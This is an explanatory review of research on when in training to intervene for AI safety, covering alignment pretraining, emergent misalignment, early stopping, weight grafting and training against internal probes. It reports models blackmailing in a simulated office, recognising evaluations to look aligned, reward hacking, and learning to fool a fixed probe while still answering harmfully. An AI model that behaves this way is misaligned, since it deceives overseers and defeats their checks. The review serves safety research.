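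The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests at three stages: after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included examples of refusal, and after one pass of fine-tuning on school math problems. The math stage tests whether refusals persist, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. The researchers generated text with both ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, and SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the warning tag.

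| Test | Best time to start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, after pretraining or instruction tuning | 20–60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after math fine-tuning | About 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against computer-optimized attack strings | 20–60% |
| Ordinary sampling, against the same attacks | Little difference |

SafeBeam requires the model to closely associate the tag with harmful content, and starting early gives the model more practice at making that association. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and concepts first, because safety training can then build on them. They didn't test this explanation.

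Models that received safety data earlier also received more of it, since they trained on the mixture containing it for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, depending on when it was introduced. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because more of this data did not consistently make models safer. But the same pattern would appear if the ideal amount of safety data were between the smallest and largest amounts they tried. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require runs that receive equal amounts of safety data at different times. The error bars come from repeatedly sampling the same models, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

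After pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This result doesn't depend on fine distinctions of timing. Removing harmful material from the training data evidently doesn't teach a model how to respond when a user brings it up.

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up behavior from such text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with higher-quality data. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well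 in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not in the other.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
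|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of good examples is large and extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The table's evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could just mean that the model's preference weakened. On the other questions, the rate didn't rise. The lower rates after filtering are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI contributes to misalignment.

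All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by training on preferences between responses. Given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, or by about 30%, because the ordinary model improved. Some of that improvement may come from the instruction rather than post-training.

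Bad examples throughout pretraining were harmful at first, but after post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

When the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. For this behavior, late insertion therefore gave most of the benefit with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, late insertion had a stronger effect than early insertion. Bad examples also had more effect when they came late, and in some cases the harm lasted through post-training.

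The training did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which later training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The evidence is also limited, because each condition was run only once and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an AI agent with real tools.

### The same reflections, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They had another model use a constitution, a written statement of the values an assistant should have, to write first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. By token count, half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text.

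The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the reflections throughout pretraining, while another's included the same reflections only in midtraining. Both then received identical post-training on conversations written in the voice of the same persona.

- **Values:** The early model followed the constitution more closely, by about 14 points on the harder questions. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, it chose the risky option about 19 points less often. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model without reflections.
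- **Jailbreaks:** These are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both models resisted them better than ordinary ones, and the late model did at least as well as the early one.

The advantage of intervening early was larger than in a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, where it was about 7 points on the harder constitution questions and 4 on the dilemmas. A small pilot could therefore miss an effect that matters in larger training runs, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

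Both models learned from exactly the same tokens, so this comparison controls the amount of data better than Sam and colleagues' does, but the tokens were arranged differently. The early model learned to predict each document and its reflection together. The late model learned to predict the documents first, then received them again in midtraining, where it learned to predict only the reflections. This difference may matter, because in the smaller experiment an early model that didn't learn to predict the harmful documents themselves lost most of its advantage on the constitution test. The learning rate may also matter. Minder and colleagues define midtraining as the cooldown, when engineers shrink the weight updates, whereas Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again for midtraining. In image classifiers, a similar reset of the learning rate removed most of the damage from early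 training on blurred images.

The two studies also tested different kinds of generalization. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems making choices much like those in the test. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply their values to dilemmas about AI. Late training may be enough for behavior close to what the training text describes, while broader values may need longer exposure. Nobody has tested both kinds of data on both schedules.

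Early training was not enough without suitable post-training. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's voice, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. With suitable post-training, the early model retained some of what it had learned even when post-training did not cover it. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, whereas an ordinary model never did.

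To test whether the effects lasted, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All the models' values got worse, but the models with early reflections still scored better than the others. Refusals weakened much more. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2% for every model. A developer who controls later training can therefore protect refusals with relatively few examples, but someone who downloads the weights has no reason to include them.

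### A few late examples against a large early dose

Midtraining also looks less durable when later data contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model chooses a ship for a trading run, with the motive of either following a charter of rules or maximizing profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, much like the parentheses sequences that fit two rules.

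When the motives later pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored profit cut that rate to 13%. But in conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

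The method of later training mattered too. In a different model with 26 billion parameters, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the researchers fine-tuned on example answers, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying answers. The task is artificial, and the 164 examples demonstrated the exact decision in the test. Still, the number of tokens used in early training is a poor measure of how well its effects will last. Baines and colleagues did not vary when in pretraining the charter documents appeared, so the effects might have lasted better if the documents had appeared earlier.

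### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one subject can also damage a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on answers containing insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

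The OpenAI researchers explain this through the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Bad car advice is more likely from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a careful assistant. Strengthening such a character lowers the loss on the bad advice, but it also brings out the character's other habits in answers on other topics.

To test the idea, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning. One that responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters was especially important. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them. As with other activation steering, this shows an effect on behavior without identifying a circuit.

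The feature could also reveal problems that the behavioral tests missed. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were bad, but the feature's activity rose substantially at only 5%. This shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioral tests. Because each mixture was a separate training run, the result doesn't show whether the feature gives advance notice within a run.

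The misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code seemed easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the model's misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though the model stayed more likely to write insecure code.

### Reports of an abrupt onset

If misalignment appears suddenly during fine-tuning, a developer could watch for that moment and stop training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) revisited a 2025 report of such a sudden change by Edward Turner and colleagues. Turner's team had fine-tuned models through a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They described a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behavior, along with an abrupt turn in the direction of the adapter's weights.

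Rao and colleagues measured such turns by comparing the adapter's weights $v$ at step $t$ with those five steps before and after:

$$\cos\bigl(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\bigr)$$

The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights reverse course. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in misbehavior, and it didn't recur when they misaligned the model a second time. The comparison is looser than it could be, because the spike came from a small adapter and the misbehavior rates came from a larger one.

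Rao and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for part of the easy recovery, which is that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Training on 40 examples of sound advice had seemed to realign the model and make it resist a second round of risky advice. When they matched the lengths, the model could be pushed in either direction again. This doesn't refute the OpenAI experiment, which used different data, but any claim about fast or lasting realignment now needs to control for length.

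Other evidence suggests that misalignment sets in gradually. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases alignment scores worsened steadily as a model's loss on the bad examples fell. They also trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss, so how much the model had learned from the bad advice mattered more than the schedule used.

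The choice of metric may explain some of the disagreement. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100 and its coherence score above 50. A slow decline in alignment can look sudden if many answers cross a threshold like this at about the same time, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used average scores, which don't have this problem.

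### Stopping before the misbehavior appears

Even when misalignment develops gradually, there can still be time to stop training if the model learns the intended task first. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this with 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the extra misalignment caused by the insecure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds tested. Three others did so with one seed.

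The table covers the seven affected runs. For each run, it shows how much of the final skill at writing insecure code, the training task, the model had acquired by the last checkpoint at which the two versions did not differ significantly in alignment.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of task skill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
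| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the measured misbehavior and kept at least 90% of the skill. The best stopping point varied, even between two seeds of the same model, so a developer would have to test each run's checkpoints. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service didn't give access to checkpoints, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about 76% of the extra misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

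These results are compatible with the steady decline Zhang and colleagues found, because a model can reach nearly full skill at a task while its loss on the examples is still falling, and misalignment may come mostly from that later part of training. The training subject also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average 39% of the way through training, and no run could avoid misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Bad medical advice is itself harmful, so there is less of a gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. The financial advice Zhang and colleagues used for training is probably closer to this case.

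The definition of "safe" is also fairly weak. A checkpoint passes if the test finds no significant difference, so a small change could go undetected. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as badly as the version trained on secure code, which is reassuring. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. In that model, early stopping seems to have kept the misalignment from showing up under ordinary prompts without preventing it.

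### Adding an early intervention afterwards

Whether an intervention has to happen early is partly a question of cost. Changing the pretraining data normally means repeating all later training before anyone can see the result. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid this with a method they call grafting. They fine-tune a model as it was before post-training, record how its weights changed, and add that change to the post-trained model:

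$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta$$

Here $\theta_{\text{post}}$ denotes the post-trained model's weights and $\Delta$ is the change learned on the earlier checkpoint. The same $\Delta$ can be applied to any later checkpoint without retraining.

Their most striking test used a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had midtrained on documents about a constitution. The table shows how often each version of the model chose blackmail in a simulated office scenario. The control was midtrained only on ordinary text.

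| Stage | Control | Midtrained on the constitution | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | – |
| After training on example conversations | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Post-training erased much of midtraining's effect. The grafted model avoided this because it received the weight change after post-training. Intervening earlier was a disadvantage in this comparison, at least for an intervention near the end of pretraining. The comparison doesn't show that a graft is more durable, since Nutter and colleagues didn't train the grafted model further. Grafting also still required midtraining in this case, because the weight change came from a model that had already gone through it.

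It seems to matter that the model learns the change early, even if the change is applied late. The researchers trained adapters at several stages of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to give it a strong concern for animal welfare. To check for side effects, they measured how decisively the model preferred some things to others. The finished chat model scored 61 without an adapter, 63 with the adapter trained before post-training, and between 32 and 44 with adapters trained at later stages. The later adapters also made the model more likely to treat invented companies and people as real.

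Grafting often had a weaker effect than training the finished model directly. In the same OLMo-3 model, the grafted version scored 42 for expressing concern for animals, compared with 57 after direct training. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with four installed behaviors, the average score was 43 with grafting and 75 with direct training. Emergent misalignment transferred only when the researchers multiplied the weight change by about 2.5 to 3. At normal strength, almost no answers were misaligned, compared with 15–17% after direct fine-tuning.

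Grafting can also exaggerate what early training would do. Nutter and colleagues midtrained a 14-billion-parameter model on the animal-welfare documents and then post-trained it in the usual order. It scored 46 for expressing concern for animal welfare, compared with 29 for a control model and 72 for the grafted model. A developer could therefore use a graft to see roughly which direction new data would push a model, but not to estimate the size of the effect.

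This is good evidence that some effects of late pretraining can be reproduced afterwards with little compute. It doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues' results for values trained from the start, because all the grafted changes started from a model that had finished or nearly finished pretraining. Nutter and colleagues expect the method to work less well for training that depends on a behavior already being present, such as teaching a model to stop cheating.

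### Which studies looked inside

Most of these experiments varied the data or the timing and measured only behavior. Some also examined the model's internal activity or weights.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they examined inside |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | When safety data began | Probes separating safe from harmful text |
| Tice and colleagues | Content and timing of text about AI | Nothing |
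| Minder and colleagues | When reflections appeared | Effect of removing a direction linked to refusal |
| Baines and colleagues | Data and method after midtraining | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | Content of fine-tuning data | Features, with tests of their effect |
| Rao and colleagues | Order of good and bad data | Direction of adapter weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learning-rate schedule and data | Activity before and after fine-tuning |
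| Schreiber and Goldstein | When fine-tuning stopped | Nothing |
| Nutter and colleagues | Where a change was learned and applied | Probes for beliefs |

None of these researchers followed a circuit through training or used one to decide when to intervene. The internal measurement most relevant to timing would have been an inconsistent guide. Sam and colleagues found that the earlier the safety data began, the more cleanly a probe could separate safe from harmful text, especially when the data included warning tags. This matched the results with SafeBeam, which relies on that distinction. But under ordinary sampling, models that started the safety data later were the safest, which suggests that a model can represent the distinction more clearly without acting on it more reliably.

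When Minder and colleagues removed the direction linked to refusal, jailbreak resistance collapsed in every model, including those with early reflections. The models with early reflections still followed the constitution better than the others. Values and refusals therefore seem to depend on at least partly different mechanisms, which could explain why early training helped one more than the other. Identifying those mechanisms would require ablating individual components, which researchers have so far done mainly for simpler behaviors.

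## Watching training compared with examining the finished model

Developers have improved models' behavior without tracking any circuits through training. Researchers who study checkpoints therefore need to show what they gain over examining only the finished model.

| | Finished model | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What the model depends on now | When a mechanism formed, what it replaced and whether training needed it |
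| Steering | Weight edits, activation steering, further fine-tuning | Changes to the data, loss or architecture while the behavior is forming |
| Cost | One set of measurements | Repeated measurements, and often repeated runs |
| Access | Final weights | Checkpoints, and for some questions the data and the optimizer's state |

### The argument from the final weights

If two runs end with exactly the same weights, the two models give the same probabilities for every input, however different their training was, so one can't be deceptive if the other is honest. They would also respond identically to further training, given the same data and optimizer state. Any effect of training that still matters, such as the traces of a forgotten language in speech models, must be in the weights. Ablating parts of the finished model also shows what it relies on now, which is what a developer needs to know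 before releasing it.

The argument is right about what determines behavior, but it leaves out how hard that behavior is to find. Nobody can run a model on every input, so researchers need some idea of where to look. In the parentheses experiments, for instance, models relied on the first symbol early in training. Anyone who had seen this would have known to test whether the finished models still did.

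Other questions can't be answered from the weights, because different training histories could have produced the same weights. These include when a tendency arose, which data caused it, and whether the next run will have it too. These questions matter most to a developer who is going to train another model.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra compared studying finished models to studying biology without evolution. A structure that looks like a working part of a model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use. It may also have been a precondition for something that formed later. Saphra conceded that causal claims need interventions as well as observation, and that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be made without knowing the model's training history.

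### Neurons that mattered only early in training

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one category of image. People could easily label these class-selective neurons, which once made them seem promising for interpretability. When researchers removed them from finished networks, accuracy barely fell and sometimes rose. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn such neurons if they don't need them.

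They scored each neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favorite category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 for one category and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8. In ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, selectivity shot up during the first epoch in all four blocks of layers. In the first three blocks it then dropped within three to five epochs. It stayed high in the last block, which has to settle on a category.

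The researchers also ablated neurons at different epochs. In the earlier blocks, removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than late, although one block showed this only weakly. The damage from removing random neurons stayed about the same. But even in the first epochs, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones, so the selective neurons were never the most important part of those layers.

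The stronger evidence comes from penalizing selectivity during training. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, whereas a penalty that began at epoch 5 made little difference. The early penalty could have reduced accuracy by disturbing training in some other way. An earlier study found that penalizing selectivity reduced accuracy only slightly, although it used smaller networks and an easier dataset. Ranadive and colleagues don't know how the early selective neurons help. They observed that early and late layers represent images very similarly at the start of training, and suggest that the late layers can then use crude category signals from the early ones.

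In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that interpretability claims can mislead when researchers ignore training. The case supports a narrower conclusion. Ablating finished networks had already shown that they didn't need these neurons, and studying training didn't change that result. It did explain why the neurons exist and provide evidence that they were needed during training. A developer who stopped such neurons from forming because of the ablation results could have made the network worse.

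### Dating a behavior and finding its source

Saphra's essay in The Gradient describes text classifiers that were fine-tuned with different seeds and formed clusters that generalized differently. The finished models were consistent with two explanations. Each run might have become trapped in one region of the loss landscape, where longer training would not help, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would join the other with more training. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better cluster.

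Checkpoints can also help show when a training example had its effect. Barez and colleagues describe TracIn, a 2020 method that estimates how much training on an example $z$ lowered the loss on a test input $z'$:

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The sum runs over saved checkpoints, $\theta_t$ is the vector of weights at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test input.

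Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the products of the gradients at three checkpoints are 4, 1 and −1. The total influence is 0.04, and the largest contribution comes from the first checkpoint. Someone who applied the same formula to the last checkpoint alone would get −0.01 and conclude that the example was harmful. The method is approximate because it leaves out what happened between checkpoints.

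Influence functions, an older family of methods, don't need checkpoints. They use the final weights to estimate how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two questions: how an example affects models on average across training runs with reshuffled data, and how it affected one particular model, given when that model saw it. The answers can differ because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence.

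A forecast of a model's final behavior can't use the finished model, because it doesn't exist yet. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which training passages a large model would memorize word for word. Partly trained checkpoints of that model were better predictors than smaller, fully trained models, though the researchers judged the method insufficient. They cared most about not missing any memorized passages, because a miss means training the full model and then finding that it leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

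### The cost of a longer record

Repeating an analysis across training multiplies the work. Ji and colleagues measured 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, which makes 22,176 combinations instead of 144. Storage grows in the same way. At two bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints take up 308 gigabytes for a model with 1 billion parameters and 308 terabytes for one with 1 trillion. The optimizer's state, which researchers need to resume a run exactly, takes up more space.

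Matching measurements across checkpoints is harder than storing the weights. Attention heads can swap roles during training, and the directions that represent a concept can drift. A probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint therefore works less well on another, as Barez and colleagues explain. One remedy is to initialize each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder, so that features keep their identity throughout training.

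Model diffing is a compromise that needs fewer resources because it compares just two models, usually from before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers used it to find the feature behind emergent misalignment. But a feature may look new when fine-tuning has only rotated the direction that represents it. Barez and colleagues advise treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis until further tests confirm it.

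Saphra saw very little overhead in checking a few extra checkpoints. That is fair when a researcher already has an analysis to run and the model's developers have released its checkpoints. Retraining experiments add more overhead, including the selectivity penalty experiment, which produced the most informative result about those neurons.

### Where the research programs disagree

Biderman and colleagues object to what they call the "fix it in post" mentality, a phrase borrowed from film production. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to learn to predict a model's properties before training ends, then to redirect a run going wrong, and eventually to design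 training that reliably gives the intended result. They regard these abilities as signs of understanding rather than as the goal, so a training recipe that worked for unknown reasons wouldn't satisfy them.

Barez and colleagues call this program "interpretability across time" and distinguish it from developmental interpretability, whose researchers mainly want to explain how mechanisms form, often using singular learning theory. Biderman's group focuses more on forecasting and preventing bad outcomes.

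The main alternative is to judge any method by whether it solves a practical problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first and using proxy tasks, measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

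Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misalignment on existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognizing them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses the same audit in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that a simple method can beat a complex one. His earlier work includes the decoding of modular addition, one of the most complete reverse-engineering results in the field.

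The disagreement is sharpest over which models are worth studying. Google DeepMind doesn't count toy models or very small language models as generally useful settings, because they may have quirks that frontier models lack. It wants projects on them to have an especially convincing link to a real problem. Most of the detailed evidence about how circuits form, including Nanda's, comes from such models. The team also particularly values work that could have an impact within two to five years, while Barez and colleagues expect the impact of developmental interpretability to come in the long term.

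The two sides also value explanation differently. Google DeepMind considers the Sonnet audit a success even though the researchers understood little of what happened inside the model. Biderman and colleagues would also want to know why the model learned to recognize tests. The pragmatic researchers sometimes ask that too, as when Google DeepMind's team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for signs that this training encourages awareness of being evaluated.

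The camps disagree less about methods than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind would welcome a complex technique based on singular learning theory if it verifiably worked. Biderman and colleagues want a science of training to supplement existing safeguards, not replace them. The camps also overlap in membership. Saphra is a co-author, with Orgad, Barez and others, of *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The paper argues that the field should judge its findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

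Anthropic's Jack Lindsey takes a position between strict proxy tasks and open-ended science. According to Google DeepMind, his team picks an interesting behavior, explores it freely and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. The steering experiment on Sonnet began out of curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

Researchers could test the practical value of watching training by using it to forecast a model's behavior. One study that Barez and colleagues cite used measurements from successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning to predict later reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well while its answers get worse. The predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time, a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that didn't. The measurements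 included the diversity of the model's outputs and how far it had drifted from its starting point, so the forecast didn't depend on finding a circuit.

### Interpretability during post-training

Before training a model, developers can use internal features to decide what it should learn. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audited preference data, pairs of responses with one marked as better. They used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that were significantly more common in either the preferred or the rejected responses. Their audit of Dolci, a widely used open dataset, suggested that models could learn several unwanted behaviors from it. A model became easier to jailbreak after training on Dolci's preferences.

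Their method for removing such lessons starts from a standard result about preference training. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal outcome of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift from the starting model. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first, but one earns 1 more unit of reward because it flatters the user. With $\beta = 0.5$, training makes the flattering response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If developers subtract that unit from the reward, the advantage disappears.

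Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways of achieving this:

- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward.
- **Data filtering** removes the examples or tokens that teach the concept.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a prompt that asks for the concept during training, so the model can attribute the concept to the prompt rather than learn it as a general habit.
- **Activation steering** pushes the model toward the concept during training, which removes the incentive to learn it.

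The interventions were tested by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. They substantially reduced the traits compared with ordinary training on the same data, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response.

Google DeepMind researchers supervised a related project in which every training example contained a misleading cue and the team could not change the data. The team instead removed the model's internal directions for unwanted concepts during training, which could also prevent emergent misalignment. Another group tracks persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits, during fine-tuning. Movement along these vectors correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. Researchers can also use the vectors to flag troublesome data in advance.

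These methods use interpretability to shape training, but their tools come from existing models, and none requires watching a circuit form. Combining them with live tracking would require measuring something at each checkpoint, comparing it with a preset limit, intervening if it crosses that limit, and testing whether the problem returns. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system does all of this at scale.

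### Training against a detector

When a developer uses an internal detector to guide training, gradient descent will lower the detector's score by whatever route is easiest. That may be to change the model's internals so that the detector misses the behavior, while the behavior itself remains. The developer can then no longer rely on the detector. The interpretability company Goodfire has made it a principle not to fight gradient descent, because many attempts to use interpretability in training fail by pushing against what the model learns from the data.

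The researchers behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the risk directly. They fitted probes to detect harmful or dishonest text from a model's internal activity, then trained the model to lower the probes' scores. For a single probe with score $z$, where a positive value means the probe detects the property, the loss for each token is

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

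A token with a score of 2 receives a penalty of 3, one with a score of −0.5 receives a penalty of 0.5, and any token scoring −1 or below receives none. A second term kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, the model quickly learned to move its internal activity to the safe side of the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, harmful answers fell substantially and the model kept most of its general ability. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model became more honest under pressure. A new probe fitted after training could still detect each property about as well as a probe on the original model.

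The models did not always improve in the way a developer would want. They rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as something innocent. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish. This answer is harmless but less candid than a refusal.

These results show that training against a detector doesn't always make it ineffective, but they don't show that the practice is safe in general. Fitting a new probe requires labeled examples of the bad behavior, and a developer would have none for a kind of deception that nobody had caught. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and more capable models may find better ways to evade a detector that is refitted during training. Keeping a second detector out of training would give developers some protection, because they could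 check whether it still agrees with the one used in training.

### The closest direct comparisons

The probe experiments also compared changing a model through training with steering it afterward. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuning against probes gave less harmful answers than activation steering at similar levels of general ability, and it needed fewer examples from the same dataset. This favors training over steering, but the experiment fine-tuned a model that was already complete.

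Acting much earlier can also have a lasting effect. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered text related to biological weapons out of 550 billion tokens of pretraining data. The models resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that make a finished model "unlearn" such knowledge may only suppress it. However, grafting a change onto a finished model prevented blackmail better than making the same change before post-training.

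None of these experiments measures the value of watching training, because the researchers didn't use what they saw of a developing circuit to decide what to do. An auditing game would be a fairer test. In an existing version, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who don't know the goal try to discover it. Organizers could give some teams only the final weights and others the training checkpoints too, with equal time and computing power. The difference in success would show how much the checkpoints help teams find a hidden goal.

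### Who can see the checkpoints

Outsiders usually can't choose between the two approaches when studying closed models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators test models through an API, which returns outputs without revealing the weights. Evaluators sometimes get a pre-release version or one without safeguards, which lets them compare behavior, but they can't ablate a component or resume training from an earlier point through an ordinary API.

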